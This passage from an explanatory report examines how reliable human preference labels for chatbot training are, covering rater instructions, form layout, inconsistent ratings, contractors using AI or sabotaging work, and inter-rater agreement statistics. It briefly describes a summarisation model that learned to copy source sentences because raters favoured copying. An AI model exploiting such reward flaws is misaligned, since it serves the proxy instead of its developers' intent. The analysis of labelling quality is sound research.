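In a survey of 298 professional annotators, most had expected both longer text and pictures in the instructions to help. They also named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating. But the choice of workforce mattered even more than the pictures. All else equal, a professional's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker.

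The pictures may not account for all of the improvement. The version with pictures also had twice as many words as the previous version and covered rarer cases. Each workforce also received the three versions in the same order, at least ten days apart, although no individual worked with more than one version.

The longest version worked best, so nothing in the study suggests that length itself does harm. But 961 words about one task is very little compared with a policy for everything users might ask a chatbot. Neither this study nor the Twitter experiment tested how many rules a rater can hold in mind. Mu and colleagues noticed a similar limit in language models, which checked a single point, such as whether an answer contains an apology, more accurately than they scored an answer against a large policy. People may have the same difficulty, but the evidence about models doesn't establish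 that.

For chatbot answers, the closest equivalent to a picture is a worked example, which gives two answers, a verdict and the reasons for it. It can show that "as a chef" breaks the rule against invented experience, but not how far the rule extends. A picture can show where an instrument ends clearly enough that other careful people will draw nearly the same line.

Examples can also teach things that their writers didn't intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked at 14 datasets of test questions that crowdworkers had written for language software. On average, about 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a simple pattern of words, and about 61% of the workers' questions followed it. In one dataset, 36% of the examples used some form of "What is the name", as did nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

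The task itself might have produced those patterns even without the examples, so the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, using instructions with or without examples. For the first dataset, 38% of the questions used "how long" when the instructions had no examples, compared with 68% when they did. For the second, the share using "What is the name" was 8% without examples and 32% with them.

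The habit also affected models. Parmar and colleagues trained language models only on questions that followed the pattern, then tested them on other questions from the same datasets. The smaller models' average score fell from 55.9 to 42.2, and the larger models' scores fell less.

These workers were writing questions, while raters mostly judge answers, but some rating projects ask for writing too. OpenAI's safety raters had to supply an ideal answer to each prompt, either by copying one or writing their own. If every sample refusal in the instructions opens with "I'm sorry", many of the refusals raters write probably will too. For raters who only choose between answers, the more likely problem is that they learn the wording of an example instead of its point. They might mark down an answer that says "as a chef" but accept one that says "back when I ran a kitchen". Parmar's experiment makes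 this plausible but didn't test it.

### The same instructions on a different form

A developer can get different labels by changing the layout of the labelling form, even if its definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 Twitter posts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and could return to the definitions at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and three people labelled each post in each layout.

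| Layout | Posts labelled offensive | Posts labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each post, hate speech first, then offensive language on a second screen | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each post, offensive language first, then hate speech on a second screen | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all posts, then offensive language for all posts | 54.4% | 33.5% |
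| Offensive language for all posts, then hate speech for all posts | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People who checked all their posts for hate speech and then for offensive language found a quarter more hate speech than people who answered both questions about each post on one screen. People who checked for offensive language second found less of it than those who checked for it first, and Kern and colleagues suggest they may have been tired by then. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and the researchers suspect it is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

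The researchers then trained separate copies of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout and tested them on posts labelled in all five. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on posts that have the label and posts that don't. For offensive language, it ranged from 77.2% for the single screen to 80.2% for the layout that asked about offensive language and then hate speech for each post. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. These differences are modest, but they come from the form's layout, which a developer might not record.

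The study can't show which layout was most faithful to the definitions, because Kern and colleagues had no set of correct labels and doubted that one could exist for hate speech. A developer with a policy could find out by testing each layout on gold items.

As with leniency about rules, some of the effect may cancel out when raters compare two answers. A form could still change which answer wins by drawing raters' attention to one quality. A rater who has just checked two answers for mistakes may give accuracy more weight in the overall verdict than one who has just scored them for warmth. Project Lily's raters write down what the user wanted before they score anything, which might have a similar effect.

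### Experiments on preference labels

Labelling posts and outlining an instrument are both narrower tasks than choosing between two chatbot replies. The best test would be to give raters the same pairs of replies with different instructions and compare their choices with those of the people who wrote the policy. Few such experiments seem to exist, even from 2025 and 2026. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a survey of 15 people that varied the wording of the prompts they rated, not their instructions.

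Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, varied how they trained and questioned people, though only for judging moves in a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Participants compared two short stretches of driving, which can be judged by the points earned so far or by how good the driver's decisions were. These criteria can favour different stretches, since one vehicle may have collected more coins while the other made better progress towards the goal.

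The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use a chosen criterion. They showed some participants the relevant numbers, trained others to apply the criterion, and changed only the question for a third group. Showing the numbers and training both brought participants' choices close to the criterion. Changing the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some criteria in some settings.

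This gives some reason to think that a developer will get more from training its raters than from rewording the question. But the game is a favourable case, because its rules fix the value of every move. The researchers could therefore calculate the right choice under each criterion, which nobody can do for a reply to someone who is grieving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that the criteria they compared mostly coincide when people judge a single reply, as in most language model training.

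In a follow-up, the researchers trained people on a criterion and asked them to apply it in a new setting. For one of the criteria, the training had no effect there, and the researchers think the task may have been too tiring. People who rate chatbot answers would face a similar task all day, since each prompt may have nothing in common with the last.

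## Does a rating record a judgement the rater holds?

A rater who sees no difference between two replies still has to choose one, and the resulting preference label looks like any other. Pollsters faced the same problem long before chatbots, because people will also answer survey questions they have never thought about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that AI researchers have worked hard on combining raters' preferences but have done very little to check whether the ratings reflect preferences at all.

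### Answers without opinions

Their argument starts from 1964 work by the political scientist Philip Converse. When the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related, which suggested that many of them had no opinion to report. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically.

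Some people work out their reasons for an answer only when someone asks the question. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995 as the construction of preference. In experiments he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people sometimes chose option A over option B but gave B the higher number when they scored the two. If raters of AI answers behave the same way, a developer that asked them to score two answers instead of choosing between them could get a different winner from the same people.

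*Satisficing*, an idea that Jon Krosnick applied to surveys in 1991, means settling for an adequate answer to save effort. A rater who could work out which of two long replies is more accurate may instead choose the longer one because checking would take ten minutes.

Non-attitudes are less of a threat to a developer with a clear written policy than to a pollster. A rater who has no feelings about chatbots posing as chefs can still apply a rule against it. The missing opinion matters when the rules conflict or don't cover a case, and the rater has to use their own judgement. Satisficing is a threat even when the rules are clear, because applying a rule also takes effort.

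### Scoring the same thing twice

To look for these problems in ratings of AI, Ghafouri and colleagues needed people who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. Most preference datasets contain no repeats, so the researchers used two that contain similar items.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to language models about subjects they chose themselves. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see.

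In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about trafficking children marked the top.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items with an embedding model, which gives texts with related meanings similar lists of numbers. They kept pairs of items that the same person had rated and that had a similarity above 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is a perfect match. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

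Some raters gave very different scores to identical or similar items. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same accurate answer about burying a geocache at 89 and then 15. In PluriHarms, one person scored two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests differed mainly in their technical vocabulary.

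The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent pairs from PRISM in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. They sorted them by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Diagnosis | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
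| Measurement artefact, such as a misunderstood task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with the user about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

A rater could see the reply about West, for example, as balanced or as evasive. A rater who thinks first of balance will score it higher than one who thinks first of evasion, and the same rater may think first of balance on one occasion and of evasion on another.

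### How many of the inconsistencies are real?

The headline counts of inconsistent pairs include many that a careful rater should have scored differently, because the two answers were different and a rater's job is to prefer one answer to another. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of scores come from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues read the prompts and decided that four of those pairs weren't equivalent. For instance, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asked about teenagers. The researchers expected the first to score as more harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were differences of more than 15 points in the direction they expected. Not counting these as inconsistencies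 lowers the rate from 36% to about 20%.

Li and colleagues built the dataset in a way that makes such differences likely. They had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to plainly harmful, and kept no more than two. Two prompts on the same subject may therefore have similar wording because one was deliberately written as a more harmful version of the other. An embedding model captures that difference poorly, since changing an age or adding a stated purpose leaves most of the text the same.

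That leaves three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, with 281 pairs of scores. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Hardly anyone was inconsistent about two harmless questions on the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but the gap was more than 30 points for 24% of people on the reactor prompts and 22% on two prompts about finding security flaws in an app.

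Even the security prompts may not be equivalent. One specifies that the researcher won't exploit the flaws, while the other asks for detailed steps. For a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues decided that a stated wish to avoid danger made a prompt less harmful. A participant who applied the same reasoning to the security prompts would judge the first less harmful and so look inconsistent. One researcher made all these decisions, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent checks would help.

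The 15-point threshold is also debatable. It is about a seventh of the slider's length, and PRISM's participants had no number to remember. The researchers chose it because it was close to one standard deviation of the differences between a person's own scores. When they used a wider set of pairs and required a difference of two standard deviations for each person, 21% of pairs in PRISM and 15% in PluriHarms were still inconsistent, compared with 54% and 37% at 15 points. The 54% is hard to reconcile with the 20% in the main results, and the appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity cutoff where the main text has 683.

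The 44 exact repeats avoid the question of what counts as similar, but they don't show how often people gave a repeated answer the same score, because the researchers examined only inconsistent cases. The diagnoses also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings, and they classed all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes. Their finding that content strongly predicts the diagnosis is therefore less informative than it sounds.

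Some of these repeated ratings may not have been given on separate occasions either. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and a model may well give the same reply to a "thank you" twice. One person gave 100 and 50 to identical replies to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." If both replies were on the screen together, the scores don't show an opinion changing over time. The greeting is stronger evidence of change, because three scores for one model's answer would have to come from at least two screens. But the whole task took about 70 minutes on average, while Converse's respondents had months between answers.

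### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but the analysis in their appendix gives a smaller figure. They repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported 18.6% is apparently the sum of the two.

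Dropping one half would move the overall average rating by only about half of the 13 points they also attribute to filtering, which is the gap between the two halves.

This analysis also defines inconsistency differently, using a person's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, rather than repeat scores. It divides the variation in those scores by the variation in a random selection of the same person's scores. A person who sees little difference between prompts on a theme gets a low ratio and counts as consistent.

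Yet the prompts within a theme were meant to range from mild to severe. In Li and colleagues' example of their method, the versions run from how to buy a gun legally to how to smuggle guns without getting caught. The measure could easily rank a rater who scores both prompts above 90 as more consistent than one who scores them 5 and 95, even though only the second rater has followed the content closely.

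That may also partly explain the study's worrying finding that inconsistent raters were more lenient. People with lower ratios gave higher harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But anyone who scores nearly everything on a dangerous theme close to 100 will show little variation, so strictness alone could produce a low ratio. A developer that removed the half of its raters classed as inconsistent might lose the people who were best at telling a curious question from a dangerous one.

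### From sliders to choices

Most preference training uses choices between answers, and a rater whose scores vary can still choose consistently. Suppose someone scores two answers 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Tuesday. Both scores fell by 20 points, so both count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule, but the rater scored the first answer higher on both days. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider was more demanding than ranking and added noise to each person's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than judging something in the abstract, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

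Choices between two close answers may be no steadier than scores, though, and their unsteadiness is harder to detect. If a rater picks A but would have picked B an hour later, the dataset records only A, and nobody can tell that the choice was unstable unless the rater compares the same pair again.

Neither dataset asked people to apply anyone's policy, which is a larger reason for caution. PRISM gave participants no guidelines on what made an answer good, and PluriHarms told them to use their own values. Röttger's annotators agreed with each other far more when they had detailed guidelines, so raters with detailed instructions may also be steadier. The two datasets are better evidence about projects like Anthropic's early one, which let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant.

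### Is it just inattention?

A simpler explanation is boredom. Someone who has spent an hour rating prompts may stop reading them properly, which would explain the inconsistencies without assuming that raters lack opinions or construct them as they go. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with the wording and type of content, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain.

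Neither reply rules out boredom. Passing an attention check shows that a rater was attentive at that moment, but attention may well vary with content. Of the 44 exact repeats, 26 were greetings, similar pleasantries or factual questions, the kind of material people skim.

The difference between the reactor prompts is harder to attribute to inattention. On average, people scored one version 79.6 and the other 64.7. Each person saw the prompts in a random order, so inattention should have affected both versions about equally. The 15-point gap in the averages suggests that the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction. One version may have sounded less alarming, or people may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers didn't. Either way, a developer that used only one version would get systematically shifted labels.

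The cause matters to a developer because it determines what might help. More breaks could reduce boredom but would not help a rater who has no view on whether a greeting deserves a 50 or a 100. The developer could drop such items, or ask only whether the greeting is acceptable.

### Consistent and wrong

All of these tests detect raters who contradict themselves, so they miss a rater who misunderstands the task in the same way every time.

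Suppose a developer's policy is that a helpful answer gets the user to the next step. A user writes that their landlord won't return a deposit. One answer explains tenancy law at length, and the other gives the deadline for a claim and drafts a letter. The developer would choose the second answer, but one rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and chooses the first.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four checks on consistency, and this rater passes them all. The rater still chooses the explanation if the developer shows the pair again next month, swaps the order of the answers, or asks which one "assists the user effectively". On a similar pair about a delayed flight, the rater again prefers the answer with more information.

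The researchers recognise this limit. They describe the rater as having a genuine preference, but about a quality other than the one the developer meant to measure. They suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, and testing statistically whether groups of raters interpret the same question differently. Comparing groups won't help if nearly everyone shares the misreading, because agreement among raters would look like success.

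Consistency checks could even make matters worse. The paper proposes giving consistent raters more weight when training the reward model. That would reduce the influence of a rater who hesitates between the explanation and the letter, and increase the influence of one who always chooses wrongly. Gold items would catch the error because they compare the rater's choices with those of the people who wrote the policy, instead of with the rater's own past choices.

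### Raters who don't make the judgement

Some labels don't reflect the rater's judgement because the rater never made one. Cox, who spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, reported that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three said colleagues used AI "all the time" and that the company had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using it, saying they "just needed a little boost" and found no joy in the work.

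The documents describe AI-detection software as unreliable and tell the people who review raters' work not to rely on it. Reviewers look instead for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and unusually fast work. They don't tell raters their reasons, so that raters don't learn what to hide, but this leaves a wrongly accused rater with little to respond to. The method works mainly on written comments, because a bare choice between A and B contains no words or punctuation to examine and only its timing could look suspicious.

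The contractor who told Cox about choosing at random also admitted to sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose, but doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of others rating too. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which gives the remark in full, reports that the contractor nevertheless felt "paid to make AI worse".

The contractor is partly right about the numbers. Suppose 90 of every 100 honest raters would choose answer A. If ten of the 100 choose at random instead, A's total falls to about 86. If those ten deliberately choose the answer they think worse, it falls to about 82. A still wins easily in both cases, though the gap between the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8 with guessing or 1.5 with sabotage. But when a developer collects only one label per pair, a saboteur decides some pairs alone.

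If ten raters secretly consult the same chatbot, their labels record its preferences ten times, including its systematic errors. The chatbot's verdict might sometimes be closer to the policy than a tired rater's, but the developer doesn't know which model the rater used or what the rater asked it, as it would with an official AI grader.

### How common is it?

Anonymous accounts can show that something happens and sometimes how, but they can't show how often. Other evidence supports the reports of AI use. Internal rules forbid it, two of the three OpenAI contractors described dismissals, and Mercor, a company that supplies raters, told Cox that it removes people as soon as it confirms they have used AI. The account of sabotage has only one source. People who are unhappy with their work may be more likely to talk to a reporter, and "tons" could mean 1% or 30% of a workforce of thousands.

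The measured rates of language model use among crowd workers are from 2023 and from a summarising task rather than preference rating. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. From keystroke records and software trained to recognise AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

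In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues set a similar task on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants. They estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI. They then tried to prevent it in a second group of 720. The estimated rate was 27.6% with no restrictions, and 15.9% when they told workers directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy.

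Asking workers afterwards was a poor way to find out whether they had used AI. The researchers identified 31 people whose AI use was especially clear, because they had finished impossibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it.

Summaries that the software classed as AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it classed as human, so the AI-assisted work was not obviously bad. Those classed as AI-written were also much more alike. That uniformity is a serious loss for a developer that wants a range of human opinion, but one that only wants its policy applied should worry more about whether the chatbot's judgements match the policy.

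These rates may not hold for preference labels. Summarising a medical abstract is laborious, and a chatbot can do it in seconds, but choosing between two short answers may take less time than pasting them into a chatbot. Written criticisms, such as those in Project Lily, are more like the summaries. Chatbots have also become much better and more widely used since 2023, and Veselovsky and colleagues expected their estimates to go out of date quickly. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for people who rate AI answers.

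### Time limits and unclear standards

A rater who wants to judge carefully may not have enough time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. About 69% had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time.

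One former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described projects that allowed about five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired if it ran past its maximum time, and the worker received nothing. This rewards quick guesses over careful judgements, which may go unpaid. Skipping a difficult task is more honest than guessing, but it leaves the long and complicated cases to the workers most willing to rush them.

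Workers also had trouble finding out what counted as good work. Only 14% said the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some never learned why a reviewer had rejected a task. A rater in that position has a reason to guess which answer the reviewer will accept instead of working out which one the policy favours. The guess may serve just as well if the reviewer understands the policy, but otherwise the rater learns the reviewer's mistakes.

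The survey is limited as evidence about labels, mainly because it recorded what workers thought of their conditions and didn't check their labels for errors. AWU-CWA and TechEquity both campaign on the issue, and they recruited workers through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The respondents included content moderators and writers as well as people who rate AI answers. Their median pay was $15 an hour, far below the rate reported for Project Lily, so conditions on better-paid projects may be different.

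The report says Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised AI answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This change bears directly on non-attitudes, because skipping a task had worked much like answering "I don't know" in a survey. Under the newer rule, a rater who can follow the grammar of an answer about drug interactions but not the pharmacology still gives a rating, and anyone who sees only the score can't tell which parts the rater understood.

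## What does agreement between raters prove?

Developers often give the same item to several raters and count how often their verdicts match, because a single preference label doesn't show whether the rater guessed or misread. Low agreement is a warning sign, since raters who are inconsistent with themselves won't reliably match anyone else. High agreement is harder to interpret, because raters can match by chance or by making the same mistake.

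### Measuring agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If they choose the same answer in 73 of 100 pairs, their agreement is 73%. But two people choosing by coin toss would match on about 50 pairs, so part of the 73% is due to chance.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

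Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater used each label as often as before but ignored the items. On a balanced two-way choice, each rater picks A half the time. By chance, both would pick A on a quarter of the items and B on another quarter, so p_e is 0.5. With 73% agreement, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.46, which is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

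*Krippendorff's alpha*, the work of the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement after shuffling all the labels across items. For a two-way choice, two labels disagree by 0 if they match and by 1 if they don't. For a scale, researchers often use the squared distance, so that a 2 and a 6 disagree far more than a 5 and a 6. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, while alpha works for any number, even if each sees only some of the items. For 73% agreement on a large, balanced set of two-way choices, alpha is also about 0.46.

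When nearly every item gets the same label, correcting for chance can produce a low score even though the raters almost always agree. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether chatbots can tell when a user's known preference should guide an answer. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of situations made a properly controlled comparison. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%, yet kappa was 0. Someone who accepts everything will agree with someone who accepts 99.5% of items on exactly 99.5% of them, whatever the items are, so the annotators agreed no more than chance would predict. Alpha is also exactly 0.

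The same annotators judged whether the user's preference applied in each of the 400 situations. They agreed slightly less often, 99.25% of the time, but kappa was 0.985. The preference applied in about half of the situations, so they could hardly have agreed that often by chance.

The annotators may have judged the 200 pairs well despite a kappa of 0, but their labels give no evidence that they would spot the same faulty pair, since only one of them found any fault. A developer has the same problem when raters look for a rare breach of policy. If one answer in 200 claims a personal experience, two raters who never flag anything will agree perfectly and miss every case. This is less of a problem when raters choose between two answers, because shuffling the order of the answers makes A and B about equally common choices.

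### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose the policy has one right verdict on every pair, and two raters each reach it with probability p. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

At 73% agreement, each rater would follow the policy on about 84% of pairs. This is higher than the agreement rate because when two such raters disagree, one of them is still right.

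The equation also has a solution at about 0.16. Two raters who had understood the policy backwards, and so chose the wrong answer 84% of the time, would also agree on 73% of pairs, so you couldn't tell from their agreement rate that they had misunderstood it.

The 84% also depends on all pairs being equally hard. Suppose instead that both raters always get 46% of the pairs right and toss a coin on the other 54%. They agree on all the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, so they still agree on 73% overall, but each follows the policy on only 73% of pairs. For equally skilled raters with independent errors, 84% is the highest accuracy that 73% agreement allows, and their accuracy is lower if pairs vary in difficulty.

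Independence is the most doubtful assumption, since raters read the same instructions and the same answers. Suppose two raters always choose the longer answer, and the policy favours the shorter one on 20% of pairs. They agree on every pair, so kappa is 1, but they are right only 80% of the time. Two independent raters who are each right 84% of the time would agree on only 73% of pairs. A developer that selected raters for agreement would therefore keep the less accurate pair.

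### When raters preferred copying

OpenAI encountered a shared preference of this kind in one of its first projects. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, using raters who picked the best of four summaries. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% in its Reddit summaries.

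By majority vote, groups of three raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary for 89% of the articles and 97% of the posts.

A sentence copied from an article is usually still true. Ziegler and colleagues found 29 of 30 news summaries and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying in the instructions. They doubted that the penalty for inaccuracy fully explained why raters rejected the human summaries, and concluded that raters weren't evaluating the quality the researchers had in mind. They noted that copying is very easy to check, so raters who mostly look for it can work quickly.

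The quality checks also relied on agreement. Scale AI, the company that supplied the raters, had a few trusted raters label a large set of items and kept those on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into the other raters' work to check their labels. If the trusted raters favoured copying too, other raters would have done better on the test by favouring it. Test items labelled by the people who wrote the policy could have revealed this preference.

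### What projects have reported

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes OpenAI's next attempt at the same kind of task, in which the researchers worked much more closely with raters. They gave new raters feedback on practice items, kept those who agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. On the comparisons the researchers had labelled most heavily, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error, 2 and 4 points respectively, are too wide to show that raters matched the researchers' judgments better than the researchers matched each other's. Across the reward model's training data, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time.

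Some of that disagreement was random error. Taking the majority of three raters' labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers all made independent errors at the same rate, the formula above would predict a rise to about 78%. The close match is reassuring, but mistakes that raters and researchers share wouldn't show up in it.

InstructGPT's figures are a further reason not to treat agreement as a sign of fidelity. Ouyang and colleagues screened contractors against the researchers' own labels, and those contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They also hired a separate group from the same suppliers without screening, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. The groups may have judged answers of different difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that screening reduced agreement. But the second figure does show that labelers can agree often without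 having been checked against the policy.

More recent percentages are in a similar range. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, 16 carefully selected people compared pairs of answers, with four judging each pair. Their agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%, depending on the kind of task. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students compared 300 pairs of answers in Chinese, and any two of them agreed on 76.7% to 80.0% of the pairs.

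Studies that let raters say how much better an answer is often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which usually weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated it in *Diverging Preferences* for the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported a far higher value in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for a newer Nvidia dataset with more than 40,000 pairs and more than 6,400 raters.

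| Study | What raters judged | Agreement between raters | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries | 72–73% | 73–77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Chatbot answers | 72.6% screened, 77.3% unscreened | – |
| Bai and colleagues | Two chatbot replies | – | About 63% |
| *HREF* | Two chatbot answers | 59.5–74.3% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Two answers, with strength of preference | Weighted kappa 0.268 | – |
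| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Difference between two scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 | – |
| Jin and colleagues | Two answers, ties allowed | 76.7–80.0% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Two answers, with strength of preference | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering | – |
| Lu and colleagues | Whether a reply is acceptable | 87.7%, kappa 0.728 | – |

All the figures for raters' agreement with researchers come from 2020 and 2022. The newer figures measure reliability, so a developer can't use them to judge how faithfully the labels follow the intended policy.

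### Why the figures are hard to compare

The way researchers count ties can change the agreement rate, even when the raters' choices stay the same. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers. They choose the same answer on 60 pairs and opposite answers on 20. On the other 20, one rater declares a tie and the other picks an answer. If the researchers count those ties as disagreements, the agreement rate is 60%. If they drop those pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues did when either rater was indifferent, the rate is 75%.

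The agreement rate also depends on what is counted. Lu and colleagues asked their annotators to mark which of four candidate replies were acceptable in each situation. When each reply is counted separately, the annotators agreed 87.7% of the time, but they marked exactly the same set of replies in only 62.0% of situations.

Easy items raise agreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that the least proficient raters agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, and the most proficient on about 85% of the easiest. *HREF*'s raters had to get nine out of ten clear-cut pairs right to join the project, but agreed much less often on its ordinary pairs. Jin and colleagues collected answers from 65 models, the largest of which had several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, so some of their pairs probably matched a strong answer with a weak one.

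Filtering has the largest effect on measured agreement. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for each pair, on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. They discarded any pair for which a rater marked neither answer as valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three labels closest to each other, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They then measured agreement among the labels they had kept.

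Discarding outlying labels can produce high agreement even when raters choose at random. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers. At least three must choose the same one, so a developer that keeps the three most similar labels will always find perfect agreement, with a kappa of about 1. Nvidia's raters were certainly not choosing at random, and the longer scale makes the effect less extreme. Still, the kappa of 0.890 measures agreement among the labels kept after filtering, and is weak evidence of how often two of the raters would agree on a new pair of answers.

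The weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 was 0.389 without filtering, and Wang and colleagues give 0.878 for its filtered successor, HelpSteer2-Preference. The gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the lower figure comes from subtracting one answer's score from another's and the higher one from asking raters to compare answers directly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Bansal and colleagues found that the two methods produce significantly different preferences.

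Weighted kappa also depends on how widely raters spread their labels across the scale. In Nvidia's data, kappa was lowest, at 0.857, for the multilingual pairs, which a different supplier's raters had labelled. Their labels clustered near the middle of the scale. Such labels would be close together even by chance, so a disagreement of the same size lowers kappa more. Wang and colleagues suspect that one supplier may have trained its raters to express stronger preferences, although easier prompts could also explain the difference.

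With squared distances, "slightly better" for A and "slightly better" for B count as a small disagreement, but if the developer's policy favours A, the second label is wrong.

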